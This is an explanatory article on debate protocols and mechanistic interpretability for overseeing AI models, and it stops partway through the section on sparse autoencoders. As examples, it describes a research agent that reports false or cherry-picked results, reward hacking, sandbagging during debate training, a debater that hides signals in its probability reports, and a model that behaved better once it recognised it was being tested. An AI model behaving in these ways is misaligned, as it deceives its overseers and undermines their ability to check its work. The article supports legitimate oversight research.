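# Debate and Mechanistic Interpretability as Ways to Understand Advanced AI Models

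## The problem of judging a model that is hard to check

Debate and mechanistic interpretability are two research programmes in AI safety, the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing harm their developers did not intend. Both address the problem that people increasingly rely on AI models whose work they cannot check. In debate, two models argue about an answer in front of a weaker judge, who picks the winner. Mechanistic interpretability examines the computation inside a model. Researchers have proposed each as a way to reach trustworthy judgements about models more capable than their supervisors, but they disagree about how far one could replace the other.

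The difficulty starts with how developers make these models. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. A training procedure, rather than a person, adjusts the weights little by little until the outputs score well on some measure. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers do not need to understand the resulting mechanisms, and almost never do. People often provide the measure used in training by rating outputs, and training then makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. This works as long as the raters can tell good work from bad.

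### A result and an afternoon to check it

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) describes a setting in which people might no longer be able to judge a model's work. An AI company runs an AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks on its own, in a data centre with no outside connection, and sends it research questions. In a fixed period, say twelve hours, the agent does work that would take people one to two weeks and returns something like a research paper. The paper's concern is that the agent might sabotage the research by reporting false results.

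Suppose the engineers want to be able to delete dangerous knowledge from a model, so they ask the agent for a training method that gathers this knowledge in one removable part of the network. The next morning the agent reports that the method works and that, after the deletion, the model's score on a test of the dangerous knowledge falls to chance. The supervisors have an afternoon to check this, which is enough time to read the report, look over some of the code and perhaps rerun one experiment. Repeating all of the work would take the week or two that the agent was supposed to save them.

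People checking an agent's work want to know whether its result is correct. They also want to know how the agent reached it, and what the same process would produce on future questions or when nobody will check the answer. An agent can reach a correct result through an unreliable process, or a wrong one through a process that usually works.

Suppose the agent tried thirty versions of the experiment and reported only the one that looked good, and that the method happens to work anyway. The result is correct, but the supervisors would be foolish to rely on the agent's next one. Image classifiers provide a real example. Sharkey and colleagues cite models that recognised fish by the fingers of the fishermen holding them. Such a model labels fish correctly in anglers' photographs, but the cue is missing when the fish is in open water. Conversely, the agent might run a sound experiment and report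 everything honestly, yet still be wrong because the test software had a bug that nobody knew about.

The process behind a model's answers matters even to someone who cares only about correct results, because it determines where the errors fall. A bug causes errors regardless of whose interests they serve, but a process aimed at approval or sabotage would place them where the checks are weakest. Buhl and colleagues define honesty as giving correct answers, so a model that errs because of a bug counts as dishonest, and one that cherry-picks but happens to be right counts as honest. This definition is defensible for their purpose, since training can reward correctness, and they compensate by assuming that every remaining error has the worst possible consequence. But applied to interpretability, the definition loses the distinction between how a model reached an answer and whether the answer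 is correct, which is the reason to look inside the model at all.

### Terms and origins

Scalable oversight refers to methods that let a weaker supervisor judge or train a stronger model, usually with help from other models. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, require that such supervision stay effective once models reach broadly human-level performance, including where a model has knowledge that people lack or acts to mislead them. Debate is the best-known of these methods. A judge, either a person or a weaker model, decides who wins the debate, and in training that verdict becomes the reward. In the research-agent case, a second copy of the agent would attack the report, perhaps by pointing to one line of code that corrupts the test, and the supervisors would only have to judge the dispute over that line, not the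 whole report.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its outputs, through its weights, which stay fixed after training, and its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Sharkey and colleagues judge understanding of a network's mechanism by whether it lets someone predict the network's behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or achieve another practical goal, such as controlling the network more precisely. An interpretability researcher reading the agent's report might ask whether the computation behind the sentence "the score falls to chance" used the experiment's logs at all.

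Black-box methods use only a model's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its weights or activations. Debate in its basic form is black-box because the judge reads only text, and mechanistic interpretability is white-box by definition.

The two programmes share some of their founders. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) lists five research problems, including scalable oversight, and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot's owners want to know how happy a user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours. That inspection would take too long to repeat for every training example, so developers use signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt on the floor. Interpretability appears outside the five, as "transparency", in a single bullet among related problems near the end of the paper.

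Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the paper, then joined Geoffrey Irving to propose debate. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), they hypothesised that the best play in such a game yields honest information far beyond what the judge could work out alone. Chris Olah, another co-author, led the work on circuits, the small groups of connected parts that carry out a recognisable step of a network's computation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues introduced this work in *Zoom In* (2020). They reported that, after thousands of hours studying individual neurons in an image-recognition network, they could read meaningful algorithms off the weights. Both proposals came out of OpenAI. Governments have since taken an interest in debate. Irving and his co-authors on the research-agent sketch work at the UK AI Security Institute, and *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) came from a collaboration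 with its Australian counterpart.

### Training signals and audits

Irving and colleagues call alignment, or making a model's behaviour match what people want, "a training-time problem" because a model's incentives are hard to repair after training. Their design therefore uses debate during training. The judge's verdicts serve as the reward, so the model learns to give answers that hold up under criticism. Once training ends, the company can drop the debate and let the model answer directly.

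An audit examines a finished model without changing it, and mechanistic interpretability is usually a tool for this kind of work. *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (2020) recounts a 2018 classification that separates specification problems, where a system's behaviour differs from the goal its designers intended, from assurance problems, which concern understanding a system and keeping control of it. The classification places interpretability under assurance.

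The share of debates that a judge decides correctly and the share of hidden flaws that an audit uncovers are different quantities, so a higher number for one does not make it the better method. People often compare the two programmes as if they measured the same thing, but a training signal and an audit can tolerate different errors. Buhl and colleagues expect random errors in a judge's verdicts to average out over the course of training. Systematic errors do not, because training pushes the model towards whatever the judge wrongly rewards. An audit gives only one verdict on one model, so its errors cannot average out, and if the auditors miss a flaw, the company deploys the model with it. However, the model has not been trained to pass the audit unless the developers feed the findings back into training, in which case the audit becomes a training signal and is just as vulnerable to systematic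 errors.

The same method can be used both to train a model and to check its output. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) distinguish using scalable oversight to train models to be honest from using it to catch false statements while a model is in use. The safety case sketch uses debate for both purposes. The company would train the agent by debate, and it would also run several debates on the agent's final paper and use the paper only if it was judged true every time. Interpretability can also play a role in training. Buhl and colleagues strongly expect that developers will need new white-box techniques to show that a model did not hold back its best play during training.

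### What makes a judgement trustworthy

Accuracy is the obvious requirement, and it is easy to misread. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues imagine a procedure they call OpenTrust, in which the model picks whatever answer it likes and the judge always believes it. In their trial on school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. OpenTrust would therefore beat any procedure that depends on a weak judge's own discernment, although it contains no oversight whatever. They propose to measure instead how much better a model fares by arguing for the truth than by arguing for a falsehood:

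$$\text{ASD} = \log p_{\top} - \log p_{\bot}$$

Here ASD stands for "agent score difference", $p_{\top}$ is the probability that the judge gives the true answer after hearing a model argue for it, and $p_{\bot}$ is the probability that the judge gives the false answer after hearing a model argue for it. A judge who believes the truthful model with probability 0.8 and the lying model with probability 0.6 yields a score of about 0.29. The judge in OpenTrust believes both completely, so the score is zero. Supervisors who approve every report from a usually reliable agent are in the same position. Their approvals are usually correct, but the agent would get the same approval if it lied.

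It also matters whether anyone knows the error rate. Amodei and colleagues wanted statistical assurances about how often a system would fail on unfamiliar data, and the safety case for the research agent similarly depends on an upper bound ε on the fraction of cases in which the agent errs. If the agent takes 10,000 actions and ε is 0.1%, up to ten of them may be bad, and the company has to judge whether ten bad actions, chosen as cleverly as possible, could do unacceptable harm. The bound is useless if one bad action would be enough, so Buhl and colleagues confine the main argument to settings where a small number of mistakes cannot do much damage.

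Third, the method must still work when developers optimise the model against it. If the cleaning robot is rewarded for an office free of visible mess, it might cover the mess with something opaque or disable its own vision. This is reward hacking, which means earning reward by exploiting errors in the reward signal instead of doing the task. Similarly, if supervisors reward reports that convince them within an afternoon, training will favour convincing reports, even if they are inaccurate. White-box methods can also fail this way. If developers rewarded the agent for low readings on a lie detector built from its activations, training could lower the readings without stopping the lies. Even a check that isn't used in the reward can fail against a capable model. Amodei and colleagues discuss planting deliberate vulnerabilities as trip wires, but warn that a sufficiently capable agent might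 recognise and avoid them, then do harm less visibly.

The last requirement is to cover cases that nobody has tested. The supervisors may check five reports closely and then rely on five hundred. Irving and colleagues acknowledge that debate is not designed to solve this problem and that developers will need other methods alongside it. The safety case sketch addresses it by continuing to train the agent during deployment, which helps only if the company can tolerate the mistakes that come before each correction. Interpretability could in principle help more, since someone who knows the mechanism could predict behaviour on untested inputs. But this is still an aim, and Sharkey and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the field had considerable progress to make before it met most of its goals.

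### Why researchers test on stand-ins

To measure any of this, researchers need ground truth, an independent way of knowing the right answer. Ground truth is scarce in scalable oversight because, as *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) observes, humans by definition struggle to evaluate the tasks that call for it. When a model trained with scalable oversight seems to misbehave, it is therefore unclear what the overseer should do, since they may have caught a failure or may have failed to follow a correct answer.

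Interpretability researchers also have no known correct answer to check their explanations against, because nobody wrote the algorithm that the network runs. Sharkey and colleagues mention a small network that learned modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces) using a Fourier transform, a strategy that researchers understood only in retrospect. Anyone who had judged explanations by how closely they matched the way people add would have rejected the correct one.

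Oversight researchers get around the shortage by making the judge weak on purpose. In "sandwiching", a design that Cotra proposed in 2021, the model is better at a task than ordinary people and worse than experts. The non-experts have to get reliable answers from the model without help from the experts, who only grade the answers afterwards. Bowman and colleagues tried a simplified version with existing answer keys in place of the experts. Their participants could chat with an unreliable assistant but could not inspect or retrain it. The tasks were specialised exam questions and questions about stories of some 5,000 words, with a five-minute limit. Participants with the assistant beat the assistant alone by about 10 percentage points and beat their own unaided scores by up to 36. The study had only five people and 100 questions per task, and the researchers excluded one person from each group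 who did better unaided than the model's best result. On the exam questions, that person scored 84%, against 57% for the other four. The exclusion makes sense because a participant who needs no help poorly represents a supervisor who is less capable than the model, but it also shows how narrow the gap between the participants and the model was.

Debate experiments often create the gap between debaters and judge by hiding a text from the judge. Bowman's slides, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, describe tests in which experienced human debaters had the full story and the judge saw only the short excerpts they quoted. Judges were right 84% of the time, but they lacked only information and could have understood the story if they had read it. The supervisors of the research agent have the whole report and still struggle to judge it. Partly for this reason, Bowman wanted to move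 to graduate-level science questions that skilled people from other fields find hard even with tens of minutes and Google.

To test an interpretability method, researchers usually train a model to have a known quirk or hidden aim (a "model organism") and see whether the method finds it. In an auditing game, one team plants the behaviour and other teams search for it. Researchers then know what the search should find, but a behaviour planted deliberately may be represented differently in the network from one that arises unprompted in training. Oversight experiments have much the same weakness when researchers instruct a model to defend a false answer. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues concede that their results assume current models can imitate misaligned behaviour "reasonably well", and that a procedure that does well in such tests may work only in domains where somebody already has the answers.

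## The case for debate

In the game that Irving and colleagues proposed, both debaters see a question and each states an answer, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and decides which debater gave the most true and useful information. The game is zero-sum, so the debaters gain nothing by cooperating.

Suppose two models, usually called Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bob is ahead because Bali sounds warmer, until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one side gives up because it sees nothing more it could say to change the judge's mind. The judge never hears about Bali's beaches or about Hawaii. If Alice switched to Hawaii halfway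 through, she would lose, because she would be conceding that Bali is better than Alaska.

A debate therefore follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. That path is evidence about the rest of the tree because each debater could have argued differently. If Alice had had a better objection than the passport, she would have used it. Irving and colleagues compare this to the board game Go. A beginner can't see why a professional's opening move is good, but can count the score at the end of a game between two professionals and conclude that the winner probably played better.

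The proposal relies on the assumption that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to keep a false story consistent under every challenge, while the opponent needs to find only one flaw. The rules also favor refutation, since a debater who refutes one point wins even if the other points stand. Neither debater has to lie, because both may defend the same answer. A debater may also say that the question is too hard, but it must be able to defend that claim, since otherwise pleading ignorance would always be a safe reply. Irving and colleagues treat the assumption as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting.

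Their first test used images of handwritten digits, since language models were then too weak to debate. They trained a small classifier to recognise a digit from six random pixels, and it was right 59.4% of the time. Two debaters who could see the whole image then claimed different digits and took turns revealing three pixels each to the classifier. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images, even though the liar could try all nine false digits and needed only one to succeed. With four pixels, the classifier was right 48.2% of the time when the pixels were random, and the honest debater won on 85.2% of the images. Much of the gain came from making the liar name its false digit in advance. When the liar didn't have to name one and won if the classifier guessed any wrong digit, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games. The liar could not misreport a pixel, so the experiment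 tested misleading selections of evidence but not false statements.

### What a weak judge can decide

The theoretical argument comes from complexity theory, which classifies problems by the time and memory that solving them takes. Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length. On its own, this judge can answer the questions in the class P. If an adviser may hand it a solution, it can also confirm answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a completed sudoku. These questions form the class NP. An opponent who may object extends the judge's reach again, because the judge now accepts only claims that survive every objection. Each further turn adds another layer:

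$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2\,\forall x_3 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3, \ldots) = 1$$

In words, Alice can choose an opening statement $x_0$ and answer each of Bob's replies, starting with $x_2$, so that the judge accepts her claim about the question $q$ whatever Bob says. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, optimal play decides every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs. Such a computation may take exponentially many steps, and the judge checks almost none of them.

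For example, suppose the research agent's claim that the score falls to chance is based on an analysis script with 1,024 steps, each of which turns one table of numbers into the next. The supervisors can check any single step but don't have time to check them all. Alice, the agent, states the final table, and Bob, a second copy of the agent, says it is wrong. Alice must then state the table after step 512. If Bob accepts that table, the mistake is in steps 513 to 1,024, and if he rejects it, the mistake is in the first 512. Either way, they agree on the table at the start of the disputed stretch and disagree on the table at its end, and the stretch is half as long as before.

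Suppose the error is in step 700. Bob accepts the table after step 512, rejects the one after step 768, accepts the one after 640, rejects the one after 704, and so on. Since 1,024 is $2^{10}$, ten rounds narrow the dispute to one step. Both debaters accept the table after step 699 and disagree about the one after step 700, so the judge carries out that step and sees who is right. Twenty rounds would be enough for a script of a million steps. If Alice's result was correct, every table she states is correct too, and Bob ends up disputing a step that the judge finds correct.

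The PSPACE theorem assumes that debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues call it an analogy and don't expect any practical system to solve all of PSPACE. They conclude from it only that a weak judge doesn't necessarily limit a strong model.

The second debater makes up for the lack of an exact mathematical description of human judgement. A theorem from 1992 shows that a single untrusted prover can convince a weak verifier of any true claim in PSPACE without an opponent. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) explain in *How to Avoid Debate* that this theorem doesn't carry over to AI oversight because it applies to computations that have such a description. Supervisors can only ask people questions and record the answers, so theorists model human judgement as an "oracle", a black box that returns an answer to each query. The debate theorem still holds when a computation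 consults an oracle, but the single-prover theorem does not.

### Relatives of debate

Debate began as a modification of iterated amplification, which Christiano was working on when Irving joined OpenAI, Irving says in a 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Situational Awareness in Government, with UK AISI Chief Scientist Geoffrey Irving*. In amplification, a person breaks a hard question into subquestions, the model answers them, and the person combines the answers into an overall answer, which the model then trains on. The judgement comes from combining the answers, and each round of training lets the model take on harder subquestions. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) lists a similar method, factored cognition, in which a person splits a task into pieces small enough to solve one at a time.

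Irving worried that amplification would need very deep trees of subquestions. In debate, an adversary can keep the tree shallow by picking out the question that matters. If the judge can compare any two destinations, the holiday debate takes only two statements, while the number of levels in an amplification tree grows with the logarithm of the number of destinations.

Other methods remove the opponent or change its role. In recursive reward modelling, people train a model to help them evaluate and rate the next model's work. Critique models allow only one round of criticism, in which a critic lists an answer's flaws and a person or another model uses the list to rate the answer. In prover-verifier games, a prover writes solutions that a weaker model, the verifier, checks and then accepts or rejects. The methods overlap in practice. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive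 Debate*, point to large-scale training for mathematical reasoning in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism.

### When nobody can find the flaw

In the halving game, Bob had to know at every midpoint whether Alice's table was right, which he could check by running the script himself. Much reasoning can't be checked this way, and experiments with people showed what happens in such cases.

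Irving describes these experiments in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours. At OpenAI he hired Beth Barnes, who had people debate the answers to physics questions in front of a human judge who had not seen the problem. She found and closed several loopholes in the rules, but there was one she could not close. A debater would give a long, complicated argument for a false answer, and neither debater could find the mistake in it. If the honest debater said there was a flaw somewhere, the other would reply that an opponent who knew of a flaw should be able to point it out. To the judge, this looked like a plausible argument with no counterargument.

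This is an obfuscated argument, and it defeats the halving game. Suppose the 1,024 steps are steps of reasoning, exactly one of them is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. Alice states what she has established by step 512. Bob can't tell whether the error has already happened, so he guesses a half. He has to guess correctly ten times in a row to reach the faulty step, which happens with probability $(1/2)^{10}$, or 1 in 1,024. Otherwise, the judge examines a sound step and declares Alice the winner. To catch her, the supervisors would have to run about as many debates as the argument has steps, which would save them no work over reading the whole argument.

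*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a strong enough model would always find the flaw in an argument, using an example from Barnes. Suppose a number is the product of two very large random primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but the test doesn't reveal the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them. (RSA encryption depends on this.) Alice claims that the number is prime, divides the candidate factors into ranges, and says of each range that it contains no factor. Both debaters know that she is wrong, but Bob can't tell which range contains a factor.

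Debate assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, and that assumption fails here. A debater can easily tell the lie, but neither side can carry out the computation needed to refute it. Irving told 80,000 Hours that any scalable oversight method, including amplification, could have this problem once models outgrow human supervision. Each method relies on models to produce the counterevidence, and sometimes a model can produce only the case in favour.

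### Protocols for debaters with limits

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the halving. Alice writes out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. Bob picks a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge rules on that step alone. Bob can follow the argument because he sees every step and each is small enough to check. The paper shows that the debater with the correct answer then has the higher expected payoff, even with limited computing time.

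The protocol also works for computations that involve randomness. The original halving game works only for deterministic ones, because when steps are random, Alice could invent a run in which every step is plausible but the outcome is extremely unlikely. Under the new rules, Alice states the probability of each random result. The protocol then draws the result by adding two random numbers, one from each debater, and keeping the fractional part, so neither debater can control it. The theorem requires the computation to be "K-Lipschitz", which roughly means that a small change in the probabilities of human answers changes the probability of the final output by at most K times as much.

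Writing everything out takes a lot of work. In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' example, a model that submits a large change to a codebase would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any objection in advance. This is feasible for an argument with 1,024 steps, but not for one with billions. The proof also uses large constants, which make the protocol impractical as written. In the version restated in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, settling one disputed step takes more than 19 million fresh samples if K is 1. A practical version could presumably use far fewer.

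### Stable arguments

Prover-estimator debate, the subject of the 2025 paper, still zooms in on subclaims but changes Bob's job. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability of being true instead of attacking any of them. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. At the final step, human judgement replaces Bob's estimate. Alice earns a reward proportional to the size of Bob's error, but only if she named its direction correctly.

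This shifts the task of finding the flaw in an obfuscated argument from Bob to Alice. Bob can say that exactly one of Alice's 1,024 steps is wrong and that it could be any of them. Each step is then 99.9% likely to be true, yet the conclusion is certainly false. Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, so she will almost always pick a sound step, for which Bob's estimate is off by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

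But Bob could say exactly the same about 1,024 steps that are all correct. An honest Alice could show that one step is 100% likely to be true and not 99.9%, and her reward would be just as small. The protocol can't separate the true chain from the false one, so it rejects both. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit their promise to *stable* arguments. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$, however the errors are correlated,

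$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

If a conclusion depends on every step in a chain of 1,024, an error probability of 1/1,024 per step can be enough to make the conclusion certain to fail, so $\rho$ is 1,024. Suppose instead that the conclusion is that most studies find a drug effective, and two thirds of them do. Overturning that majority requires discrediting a sixth of all studies, or a quarter of the favourable ones. An error probability of 1/4 per favourable study can therefore overturn the conclusion, so $\rho$ is 4 regardless of the number of studies.

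The theorem has two parts, with different assumptions. An honest Alice can secure a positive expected reward against any Bob if her argument is stable and she can answer every subquestion in it correctly. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob with not much more computing power than she has can limit her reward, even if her argument is unstable and obfuscated. The protocol therefore needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, and it rejects unstable arguments whether they are true or false. The extra computation Bob needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so Alice must split her argument into a few parts at a time. The guarantee against a dishonest Alice also holds only on average over questions, and Bob's winning strategy depends on the strategy Alice has already chosen.

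The proof has already been corrected once. In the interview with The Cognitive Revolution, Irving said that a paper from the previous year on obfuscated arguments had a flaw and that a revision would be out soon. He didn't name the paper, but his description fits prover-estimator debate. Its revised version, dated July 2026, has a footnote on an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. The mistaken definition of stability used the conditional probability that a subclaim is true given others, while the corrected one uses the probability of each subclaim on its own. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error and joined as authors. The theorem now holds for arguments that are stable under the new definition. Still, after leaving the AI Security Institute, Irving told 80,000 Hours that there is no good solution yet to obfuscated arguments in general.

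### The October 2026 protocol

Li and Xun later led work on a simpler protocol, published in October 2026, that covers the same stable problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says which of them are true. Bob first checks how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes among the subclaims. If it is too sensitive, she loses immediately. Otherwise he picks one subclaim at random, with odds he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues on that subclaim. After a fixed number of rounds $d$, the judge checks a single claim.

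Suppose Alice claims that 66 of 99 published papers support a statistical assumption. If most of the 99 actually don't, then at least 17 of her 66 don't either, so checking one of the 66 at random has just over a one-in-four chance of exposing her. If she had claimed 50 of 99, one bad paper would overturn the majority and Bob would have to check all 50, so the protocol rejects such arguments. Bob has to understand how the subclaims combine, but he doesn't have to know or estimate which one is false.

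Li and colleagues prove that a false claim loses with probability at least $1/\rho^d$, where $\rho$ now measures "fractional block sensitivity", a quantity from complexity theory that is equivalent to stability. An argument with three layers of such majorities, each over 99 subclaims, has 970,299 claims at the bottom. But $\rho$ is only about 4, so one debate catches a false conclusion with probability of at least about 1 in 64. At that rate, 200 debates would catch it about 96% of the time. The bound doesn't improve for the 1,024-step chain. Each halving produces two subclaims that must both be true, so $\rho$ is 2, and ten halvings give a bound of $1/2^{10}$, which is again 1 in 1,024.

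The guarantee is stronger than the earlier one in two ways. It holds for every individual question, not just on average over many. Honest play is also a dominant strategy for both debaters, meaning it is best whatever the other side does, and Li and colleagues expect training to reach such strategies more reliably. The guarantee relies on familiar assumptions: an honest Alice can find a decomposition with low sensitivity and answer every question in it, everyone accepts the rule for combining the answers, and the human verdict at the bottom counts as the truth.

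They also prove that no protocol can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Any such checker needs a number of queries proportional to $\rho^d$, even if an honest Bob helps it and it can see the whole tree of subclaims. A better protocol would have to use knowledge of how human judgement works, and Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could read the "code" of human judgement.

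A second debater may not be necessary for stable problems. Debate needs two equally capable models with the right incentives, at least one of them truthful, and Chen and colleagues doubt that developers can count on this. They construct protocols with a single prover for "robust" computations, whose output stays the same if a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. The verifier can then check only a few answers, which would not be enough if the output depended on every answer being right. Li and colleagues regard this robustness as a special case of their own condition. They also point out that the single-prover protocol needs the entire computation laid out as a fixed circuit beforehand, whereas in debate Alice can work out her decomposition as she goes. Few research reports come with such a circuit, so debate keeps an advantage for the work that matters here.

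Both approaches suggest that the company should ask the research agent for redundant evidence. Ten independent replications of the deletion result would make a stable argument, because one botched replication wouldn't overturn it. A single long chain of inference would be unstable even if every step were sound. Brown-Cohen and colleagues make a similar point about code, where Alice would supply enough tests that her case doesn't depend on any one of them. Some true conclusions surely have no redundant support, and for those the theory currently offers no method that takes less work than checking everything.

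### From theorems to a safety case

The safety case that Buhl and colleagues sketched places debate inside a larger argument with four claims:

1. The agent has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game implies that the agent is mostly honest.
3. The agent will not become significantly less honest during deployment.
4. The deployment can tolerate some errors.

The first claim is about training, and it would fail if the model deliberately debated below its ability (exploration hacking). The theorems about protocols are relevant to the second. Continued training during deployment supports the third, and the company has to secure the fourth through its choice of tasks.

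Even the second claim needs more support than a theorem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that prover-estimator debate yields correct answers at least 95% of the time if training reaches a suitable equilibrium, but the conditions are strict. With $\rho = 4$ and three rounds, the proof requires that, on all but about 1 in 25,600 questions, the arguments be stable and the model be able to answer the subquestions. Real training might do well under looser conditions, but the proof doesn't guarantee it. Models also haven't yet played anything like the long games in the theory. According to Irving, their accuracy declines after a few turns of back-and-forth.

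Two theoretical papers from 2026 question how much a working debate protocol would achieve. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* observes that a debater can often win in several truthful ways and can choose among them for its own reasons. For example, a debater defending a sound report might always pick the true arguments that also make a rival project look bad, and the verdict would still be correct.

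*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* measures this freedom in the 2023 protocol, where Alice reports a probability at each step and the judge tolerates small inaccuracies. Within that tolerance, she can nudge her reports up or down to signal something about an unrelated question. Each nudge conveys very little information, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Adding a check for persistent bias over a window of rounds reduces how much she can signal, but gives the judge more work. The measure counts information in the transcript whether or not the judge notices it or changes their mind, so the result shows that Alice has an opportunity to manipulate the judge but provides little evidence of how well this would work on people.

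The theorems above show that a correct answer has a winning defence, but not that a model in training will find either. The second paper, *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), models that training. In each round, one debater proposes an answer to a new question, the two exchange arguments, and the judge gives only a verdict. The debaters don't know the judge's exact standards in advance, so they have to infer them from the verdicts. Lechner and colleagues construct cases in which opposed debaters can never learn to answer correctly, while cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. An opponent who plays to win has no reason to make the arguments whose verdicts would be most informative. This result counts against the original design, which made the debaters opponents to stop them from colluding.

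A few wrong verdicts can also cause many more mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the right answer after each attempt, $k$ wrong labels lead to little more than $k$ additional mistakes in the long run. Lechner and colleagues show that in debate, $k$ wrong verdicts can lead to a multiple of $k$ additional mistakes, and that for some problems the multiple can be arbitrarily large. They let the wrong verdicts fall wherever they do the most harm, whereas the safety case by Buhl and colleagues relies on random errors that average out, so this doesn't refute it. But the result means that a judge who decides 99% of debates correctly may still train a model that is wrong far more than 1% of the time.

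## The case for looking inside the model

A debate tests an agent's answers and arguments, but two agents can give the same ones for different reasons. Suppose two research agents both report that the deletion method works and that the test score falls to chance. One copies the score from the experiment's logs, and the other writes down the score its supervisors expect. As long as experiments turn out as expected, the reports are identical, and an opponent in a debate would find nothing wrong with either. But when a result is surprising and the supervisors most need an accurate report, the second agent will still write down the score they expected.

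People can't tell from a model's behaviour alone what computation produced it, because many different computations can give the same finite set of answers. More testing narrows the possibilities only if somebody thinks of a test that exposes a difference, such as giving the two agents doctored logs. But whatever will make the agents behave differently is already in their weights, and the case for mechanistic interpretability is that people could learn to find it there before it shows up in an answer.

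Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, ran into this problem shortly before it released Claude Sonnet 4.5. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) recounts that the rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. Either better behaviour or a better ability to recognise tests could have explained the result. When researchers weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, it misbehaved about 8% of the time. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), argues that outward behaviour is unreliable evidence when one is looking for deceit. He compares relying on it to asking someone whether they are a terrorist.

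### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious way to look inside a network is to work out what each of its neurons responds to. Neurons are the units whose values make up the network's activations. This approach had some success with early image models. Amodei describes a neuron that detected cars by combining other signals with the output of wheel detectors lower in the picture. After he and Olah left OpenAI to start Anthropic, they tried the same approach with language models. A few neurons had a clear meaning, but the vast majority responded to an incoherent mixture of words and concepts.

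The usual explanation is superposition. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many concepts. A concept then corresponds to a direction in the activations, meaning a particular pattern of values across neurons.

A toy example shows how this can work. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts, say deletion, testing and French. It can give them three directions at equal angles:

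$$v_{\text{deletion}} = (1,\,0), \quad v_{\text{testing}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad v_{\text{French}} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

If the text is only about deletion, the neurons take the values (1, 0). A later layer can check for a concept by multiplying these values by the concept's direction and adding up the results. This gives 1 for deletion and −1/2 for each of the others, so a layer that ignores negative results finds the right concept. If the text involves both deletion and testing, the values add up to (1/2, √3/2). The check then gives 1/2 for deletion, 1/2 for testing and −1 for French, so the layer still finds the right concepts. But if all three concepts are present, the values cancel to (0, 0) and the information is lost. Superposition therefore works as long as few concepts are active at once, which is usually the case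 because most text has nothing to do with French or deletion.

Someone who studied only the first neuron would see its activation rise for deletion and fall for both testing and French, so they couldn't give it a single meaning. Real networks have thousands of neurons per layer, which leaves room for far more directions that barely interfere with each other.

### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to recover these directions without anyone naming the concepts beforehand. Researchers run the model on a large amount of text, collect its activations, and train the autoencoder to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few features. In the standard version, an encoder turns an activation $x$ into a list of feature strengths $f$, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from that list:

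$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_e x + b_e), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_d$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of $W_d$ is the direction of one feature, and there are usually many more features than neurons. Training minimises

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

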